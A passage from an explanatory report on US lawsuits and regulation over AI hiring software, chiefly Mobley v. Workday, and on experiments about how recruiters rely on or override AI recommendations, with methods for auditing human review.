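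But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. (California's civil rights regulations now contain a similar rule.) At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable if vendors could not be agents.

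The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and exclude everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet has taken no part in the choice. A five-band tool is harder to compare to a spreadsheet because, although the employer can correct the list of skills, the vendor's model determines whether a CV demonstrates them.

Workday's marketing helped Mobley at this stage. The complaint quoted Workday's website as offering to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" ("dispositioning" is recruiters' jargon for recording an outcome, often a rejection). Judge Lin cited this sentence and the night-time emails to support the inference that the software made decisions. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling contains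 no finding that Workday's tools rejected anyone. An employer's fixed rule, such as a required licence, could also produce a rejection at 1.50 a.m.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because even if Workday knew of a discriminatory effect, that would not prove it intended one. Mobley may ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerges.

### Whether Workday "recommends" anyone

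Mobley then asked to notify other applicants over forty so that they could join the age claim. Workday replied that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" an applicant's likelihood of success, and that therefore nobody could belong to a group denied its recommendation. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin compared this position with Workday's statements elsewhere.

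Workday's website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". The phrase has limited value as evidence because it may mean recommending jobs to people rather than people to employers. Workday's written answers to the plaintiffs' questions were more damaging because they described a feature, Candidate Skills Match, that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. PageUp's labels work similarly.

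Workday seemed to mean that its software could not reject anyone without the employer's involvement. Lin replied that even if this was true, Mobley's theory was that the AI *participated* in decisions, which is broader than automatic rejection. An applicant with a "low" match could therefore count as having been denied a recommendation. By the same reasoning, a vendor's assurance that its tool never rejects anyone by itself can be accurate without answering such a claim.

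In May 2025 Lin provisionally approved a nationwide collective, a group whose members must each opt in. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and who did not get a recommendation. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection. Workday objected to the group's possible size, stating that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin answered that this was no reason to withhold notice. The standard of proof was again low, and the only immediate effect was that possible members would be notified. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday failed to shrink the collective in July 2025.

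Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The order applied to federal agencies and did not stop private plaintiffs such as Mobley from bringing disparate impact claims.

### The rulings of 2026

Mobley obtained permission to add three named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, and Workday moved to dismiss parts of the expanded complaint. It argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March (HR Dive, 2026), but dismissed the claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to try again. Bussing, an employment lawyer, concluded in the commentary *What the Court Actually did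 in Mobley v. Workday* that not much had changed. The deadline for joining the age claim passed on 7 March, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Workday told HR Dive that it builds its products "with a focus on human decision-making" and does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. This would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination but a poor one to a claim of disparate impact, because a tool can disadvantage a group without identifying its members. The amended complaint alleges that Workday's tools used signs of illness such as medical leave and gaps in employment.

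Lin let that disability claim proceed on 22 June, along with the California claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, holding that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. If the plaintiffs prove their case, Workday therefore cannot avoid liability on the ground that no employer has been found liable. Lin also removed a new race claim and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

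### Test results and applicant data

Workday published an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests its products for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the test data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by disclosing outside the lawsuit that the tests existed.

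Favro, in *AI Governance*, adds that the privilege also covered the testing code and the results, and that Workday had given access only to people who needed them for legal advice. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from applicants who sue, but it will normally have to disclose privileged results if it wants to use them in its own defence. An employer in California, where anti-bias testing can support a defence, should have a report it is free to show a court. For this purpose, PageUp's offer to supply the reports behind its audit summary is more useful than a general assurance about testing.

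The plaintiffs also failed to get the applicant data of Workday's customers. Beeler held that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Favro explains that Workday's contracts require it to keep the data confidential and let customers go to court to stop a disclosure. Yet some subpoenaed employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this together. She did order Workday to hand over reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools on its own job applicants.

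### What Workday argued in November

Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked in September to proceed as a class action, in which members normally belong without opting in. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Both motions are due to be heard on 9 March 2027.

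According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent, because two different companies built the three disputed features, each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants at all. This second argument may be strong, since the plaintiffs have the burden of proof. But the scores are in data that Workday hosts and its customers control, and in 2025 Workday confirmed to the court that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed. The lack of evidence may therefore be due as much to the plaintiffs' limited access to the records as to applicants not having been scored.

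Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less convincing. If employers with the feature rejected 960 of every 1,000 older applicants and employers without it rejected 940, nearly everyone in both groups would report a rejection, even though the employers with the feature would hire a third fewer older applicants. Individual accounts like these can neither prove nor rule out an effect. That requires rejection rates by age group, and Workday notes that the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age.

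So far, the court has decided that a vendor can be an employer's agent, that the age discrimination law protects applicants from disparate impact, and that the plaintiffs' allegations are plausible enough to proceed. It has not found that Workday's tools discriminate, or that any employer delegated its decisions to them.

### Eightfold and the right to see a report

Job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another vendor of hiring software, in California in January 2026. They do not need to prove bias. Their case rests partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law best known for regulating credit reports and background checks. According to HR Dive, they allege that Eightfold used AI to build reports on them without their knowledge or consent, collected personal information from unverified outside sources, and ranked candidates by their "likelihood of success".

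The FCRA regulates companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports on them to others. An employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it may obtain such a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The person can dispute errors with the company that produced the report. The applicants say they received none of this and so could not see or correct what Eightfold had told employers about them. For wilful violations, the act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss.

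Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform uses data that candidates share or customers provide, and does not scrape social media. If true, this weakens the comparison with a background-check company that compiles files from many sources. It may not settle the case, because the act also covers companies that *evaluate* information.

Saying that humans make the decisions does little to help a vendor under the FCRA, because the act covers a report if it is meant to serve as "a factor" in deciding whether someone is eligible for a job. A vendor that tells customers to treat its rating as one factor among many may help them stay outside New York City's law, but the same statement could help an applicant under the FCRA. HR Dive described the Eightfold case as ongoing in March 2026, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the company's scores are reports under the act.

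### When a claim about a product is deceptive

A vendor's statement can also be the subject of a case itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers, who can be businesses, about something that matters to their decision. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, so an untested claim can be unlawful even if it later proves true.

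The FTC applied this rule to IntelliVision, which advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". In its complaint of December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people rather than the millions it claimed. IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, and it paid no fine. The settlement order, which became final in January 2025, prohibits the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

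The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FTC to take a similar view of hiring tests. In May 2024 it filed a complaint about three products from the consulting firm Aon: a personality test, an AI-scored video interview, and a set of cognitive games. Aon had marketed its tests as fair and free of bias. The ACLU alleged that they were likely to screen out people with disabilities such as autism, because the personality questions resemble those used in clinical diagnosis. It also alleged that the cognitive games produced racial disparities. Aon replied that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other checks. The FTC does not appear to have acted publicly on the ACLU's allegations.

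Under these rules, the exact wording of an assurance about human oversight matters. A vendor with no data from its customers would struggle to show a reasonable basis for claiming that a recruiter reviews every applicant. Most of PageUp's statement avoids this problem because it advises customers on what they should do. PageUp took more of a risk when its press release called its bias audit a "certification".

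### The HireVue audit of 2021

A vendor can also mislead people by describing an accurate audit too broadly. HireVue learned this after several years of criticism for using AI to analyse applicants' faces in video interviews. EPIC had complained to the FTC in 2019 that this practice was unfair and deceptive. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using visual analysis in new assessments, saying its research showed that it added little once language analysis had improved.

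In the same announcement, HireVue presented the results of an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The company quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But the audit examined only ready-made assessments for people applying for early-career jobs, often straight from university. It did not cover the facial analysis that had caused most of the controversy.

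Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that the report did not support a conclusion about all of HireVue's assessments. Engler also criticised the download terms, which restricted how readers could share the report. In HireVue's defence, few competitors had published any outside review at the time, and Engler could make the criticism only because HireVue let the public read the report. An employer using HireVue to hire experienced managers would still have been wrong to rely on the announcement.

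### Three uses of a statement in a dispute

In American courts, a vendor's transparency statement is often more useful to the vendor's opponents than to the vendor. These courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof that it is true, but they make an exception for statements by the opposing party. Applicants suing a vendor can therefore quote its website against it, but the vendor cannot normally submit the same page as proof that humans made the decisions.

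A vendor's statement is good evidence of what the employer was told. If an employer claims that it did not know the labels could be wrong, PageUp's warning that results can vary is relevant to what the employer knew, whether or not the warning is accurate. The party relying on the warning must still prove which version was online at the time and that the employer saw it, which is difficult with an undated web page.

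A vendor's transparency statement is also useful evidence of what the vendor intended. A list of improper uses suggests that the vendor did not design the tool for them, which matters when a Colorado court divides fault. The vendor's advertisements and default settings are also evidence of intention, and they may contradict the list. Good intentions are no defence in a disparate impact case, however. Workday's descriptions hurt it because they suggested what its software did, rather than what Workday intended.

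A vendor's transparency statement is weak evidence of what happened to one applicant. Whoever wrote PageUp's page had never seen the application, and probably wrote it before the job was advertised. Courts accept business records as proof of events if someone with knowledge made them at or near the time, as a regular part of the business. A recruiter's note on a CV can meet that test, but a web page about recruiters in general cannot. An Amsterdam court rejected even Uber's account of how its own employees worked, for lack of evidence about the particular drivers.

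An employer may also try to prove that it followed its usual routine, for example if one of the 400 applicants sues two years later. It needs a witness who knows the routine, and the vendor's staff usually do not.

| Evidence | What it adds about this applicant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software log | Whether anyone opened the file, who, and for how long | An open file is not necessarily a read one |
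| Saved label and list of skills found | What the software told the recruiter, and what it missed | Does not show how much the recruiter relied on it |
| Review record | Who decided, on what evidence and why | Weak if the recruiter wrote it after the complaint |
| Recruiter's testimony | Explains the entries and can be tested by questions | Memory fades, and the recruiter may want to protect the employer |
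| Results for the other applicants | Whether the recruiter ever departed from the labels | Shows a pattern, not the reason for this rejection |

For one of the 60 applicants whose files the recruiter read, the log, a written note and the recruiter's testimony can support one another. The log shows that the CV was open for six minutes, a note from the same afternoon records that the applicant could not work nights, and the recruiter explains in court why the job required night work. For one of the 340, the log shows that nobody opened the file. That log entry is far better evidence than any general statement that humans make the decisions, and it favours the applicant.

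Once an employer reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, including the log. If it deliberately destroys them to keep them from the applicant, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the employer. Vendors often delete data on a fixed schedule, so an employer that receives a complaint should ask its vendor in writing the same day to suspend deletion of data about that vacancy.

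## Experiments on people who review AI hiring recommendations

A review record can show that a recruiter read a file and gave a reason, but not what the recruiter would have decided without the tool's label. Researchers can test the label's effect by giving people similar files with and without a recommendation, or by changing whom the tool recommends. In two large experiments, biased recommendations shifted people's choices even though everyone was free to reject the recommendations. The results of a field study at a Danish job portal are more encouraging.

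### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist applicants for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified: two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him or her. Every remaining answer therefore chose two applicants from one group and one from the other.

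Participants saw no recommendations for their first vacancy. For the next three, a simulated AI treated the groups equally, moderately favoured one, or recommended applicants from only one. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real language models had preferred white applicants, and they also tested the same bias in the opposite direction. The figures for participants below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

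| AI recommendation, high-status jobs | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| White applicants only | 100% | 90% |
| The other group only | 0% | 9% |

When the tool's bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. They measurably resisted the tool only when it recommended candidates from a single group, and even then they followed it about 90 per cent of the time for high-status jobs and 85 per cent for low-status ones.

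Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. A one-sided tool moved these people's choices by an average of 4 percentage points when it matched a common stereotype, such as white applicants for high-status jobs, and by 49 points when it contradicted the stereotype. People may find it easier to discount a bias they recognise. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

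The researchers also tried an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that some employers use in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took it before reading the CVs were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. However, none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is a better reason to do further research than to buy the training.

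The participants were paid online volunteers, not recruiters at work. The simulated AI never recommended the unsuitable applicant, so the experiment did not test whether people would accept an obviously bad recommendation. Because the suitable applicants were equally qualified, almost every choice was defensible on its own, and a participant could have recorded an honest reason for it. Such records would reveal the bias only if someone counted the choices across many vacancies.

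### Professionals who often ignored the tool

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in summer 2023 with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

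One group of professionals worked without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its model could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They did not follow either model very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to use a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and contrast it with automation bias.

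The generic model still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they favoured men. An employer that looked only at its log would have seen that reviewers rejected the tool's advice nearly half the time, and might have concluded that oversight was working well.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

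The task was artificial, because the professionals saw six characteristics of each applicant, including income, and no CV. Gaudeul and colleagues calculate that most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI. This calculation probably overstates the value of the advice, because the researchers had trained the models on the same 528 applicants.

The professionals' pay and the warnings may partly explain why they relied on the tool so much less than the American volunteers did, and their professional knowledge may also have helped. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the other studies that tested such experts found much weaker evidence of bias. Results from online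 volunteers may therefore exaggerate how readily a recruiter follows a label, though the European experiment suggests that even weak reliance can pass on a tool's bias.

### Is the human reviewer a rubber stamp?

These results support Ben Green's 2022 argument, as summarised in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. The paper also cites Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with the monitoring work they are worst at.

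An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argues that oversight sometimes works, so the law should require organisations to test it. It cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But in the writers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Wilson and colleagues also want to keep people involved, because people are flexible and can be accountable for a decision.

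The best evidence for human review in recruitment comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could examine the list or skip it and search by hand. The researchers calculated the ratio of women's chance of being contacted to men's, so a ratio below 1 means men were more likely to be contacted.

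If recruiters had contacted only the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who didn't use the list achieved 0.81, and those who used it and then searched for more people achieved 0.85. Among the people this last group contacted, the ratio was 0.79 for those on the list and 0.88 for those the recruiters found themselves. An employer that reads only the top two bands omits the second step of looking beyond the tool's suggestions.

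The comparison between recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it is not very reliable, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look. The ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications jobs to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, so a different mix of vacancies could explain a gap of 0.04. The paper calls this gap significant but gives its size as 0.063, which does not match the averages it reports. A more reliable comparison uses only the vacancies where recruiters examined the list. In those vacancies, the ratio was 0.71 among the software's top candidates and 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from the list.

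The study has other limits. Kaya works for Jobindex, the company does not know who was hired, and a more equal list is not necessarily a better one. The recruiters also could not see names, photos or gender, which many reviewers can see. Still, real recruiters doing their normal work made choices that were less skewed than the software's. Green's criticism is therefore strong against rules that merely require a person to be present, but it does not show that human review is useless.

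### What helps reviewers

Vendors often offer explanations to help reviewers, such as PageUp's written summary of each match. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested explanations in a simulated hiring task with 294 online participants. Participants chose between pairs of applicants in three rounds of 20 and saw AI recommendations only in the middle round. The recommendations favoured men for some participants and women for others. Some participants also saw explanations, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

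Participants followed the AI about 70 per cent of the time when the applicants had comparable qualifications. Explanations did not significantly change this, and only eight people noticed any systematic bias. In the last round, which had no AI, people who had seen no explanations leaned the same way as the AI had, while people who had seen explanations leaned the opposite way. This reversal is still a bias, and the result comes from only 130 participants.

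The explanations were also misleading. When a pair included a man and a woman, the software chose by gender and then cited a score on which the applicant it had not chosen was lower. The difference was real but had not affected the choice. A commercial tool's explanations may be more accurate, but a recruiter who copied an explanation like these into a review record would be recording a specific, plausible and false reason for the tool's choice.

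HR managers may also overestimate how much explanations help them. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a screen that ranked applicants, then the same screen with one of three kinds of explanation. Managers with at least moderate self-rated knowledge of AI found the explained versions more helpful and trustworthy, but mostly did no better on factual questions about them. The exception was a list of the features that had most influenced the ranking, which raised the average score of managers with high self-rated knowledge from 1.98 to 3.35 out of 5. That group started with the lowest score, however, so the improvement may partly reflect an unusually low starting point.

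The general warning to the European professionals did not make them follow the discriminatory model any less. It may be more useful to warn reviewers about a tool's particular bias as they decide. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts decide whether to grant prisoners parole. Participants made fairer decisions with AI recommendations and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias than they did alone. But the recommendations were designed to be balanced between groups, and adding the charts improved fairness only marginally. The study was also small, did not involve hiring, and used randomly generated bias levels instead of measurements from a real model.

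Making people decide before they see the recommendation has better support. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this reduced overreliance, although people preferred and trusted other designs more. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) uses the same order because a first choice makes it clear whether the recommendation changed someone's mind. Recruitment software could also work this way and would create a useful record, but recruiters would have to read each file before seeing the label, so employers would lose most of the time saving.

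It is less clear whether reviewers do better when they must write reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A form that requires a written reason only for overrides could therefore discourage reviewers from overriding. Colorado's draft review record avoids this problem by requiring a reason for approvals as well as overrides.

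### Why an override rate is not enough

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest measure to obtain. A high rate is not necessarily good. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who made more exceptions tended to hire worse employees.

A low override rate is equally ambiguous. Suppose two employers each have a recruiter review 1,000 recommendations to invite or reject an applicant. The first has a very accurate tool and a careful recruiter. The second has a tool that makes far more mistakes, and its recruiter misses most of them. Neither recruiter overrides a correct recommendation, so both have low override rates.

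| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations the recruiter overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 0 | 130 |

Both logs contain 20 overrides and 980 agreements. The second recruiter caught only 13 per cent of the tool's errors, but nobody can calculate that rate from the log because it does not record which recommendations were wrong.

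Each employer could check whether its recruiter overrode the tool often enough by having another trained reviewer assess a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 files, without seeing the tool's recommendations or the recruiter's decisions. If this reviewer made no mistakes, they would disagree with the tool on about 4 files at the first employer and 30 at the second. Thirty in 200 is 150 in 1,000, so the second employer's recruiter should have overridden the tool far more than 20 times.

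Real reviewers make mistakes. If the blind reviewer is wrong on 5 per cent of files, and these errors are unrelated to the tool's, the expected disagreements rise to about 14 and 37. To interpret these numbers, the employer needs to know how often careful people disagree with one another, which it could measure by having two people read the 200 files blind. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently, they will disagree on about 19 files. Fourteen disagreements with the tool would then be unremarkable, but 37 would call for an investigation.

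One blind reading of 200 files takes just under 17 hours at five minutes a file. The employer with 400 applications could spread the work out by sampling 34 files from each of six similar vacancies, 204 in total. The sample should include every band, because a reviewer who knows that all the files come from the bottom band can guess the labels.

A blind sample can also cover files that nobody opened, for which an override rate is meaningless. In the earlier example, the tool left 55 suitable applicants among the 340 in the lower bands. A random sample of 34 files from those bands would include five or six suitable applicants on average, enough to alert the employer to the problem.

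### Time and agreement

Software logs can also record how long a recruiter spends on each file. Ten seconds on a long CV is strong evidence that the recruiter did not read it, but six minutes does not show that they did, since they may have been interrupted. Comparing times between bands is more informative. If a recruiter typically spends four minutes on an "Excellent Match" and twenty seconds on a "Poor Match", the label is influencing the review before the recruiter reaches any conclusion.

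An employer could measure that influence more directly by hiding the label on a random half of the files. Suppose recruiters' decisions match the tool's label 95 per cent of the time when they can see it and 80 per cent when they cannot. Seeing the label then raises agreement by 15 percentage points. This may be an improvement if the tool is usually right in those cases, so someone should re-examine a selection of them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends such blind comparisons, as well as measuring correction rates and the severity of errors. It also advises checking whether reviewers defer to the tool more for some groups of applicants than for others.

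Employers should repeat these checks, because people's reliance on a tool can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits. A better tool may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

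The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias in its article on oversight, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this bias is hard to prove without an agreed correct outcome, and considers expert testimony the only workable proof for now. An employer that hides the tool's labels from reviewers at random can measure their influence without first settling who deserved an interview. But a blind reviewer may share the tool's biases, particularly if the tool learned from past recruiters' decisions. If both undervalue the same applicants, they will agree and the sample will not show the problem, so the employer also has to compare results between groups.
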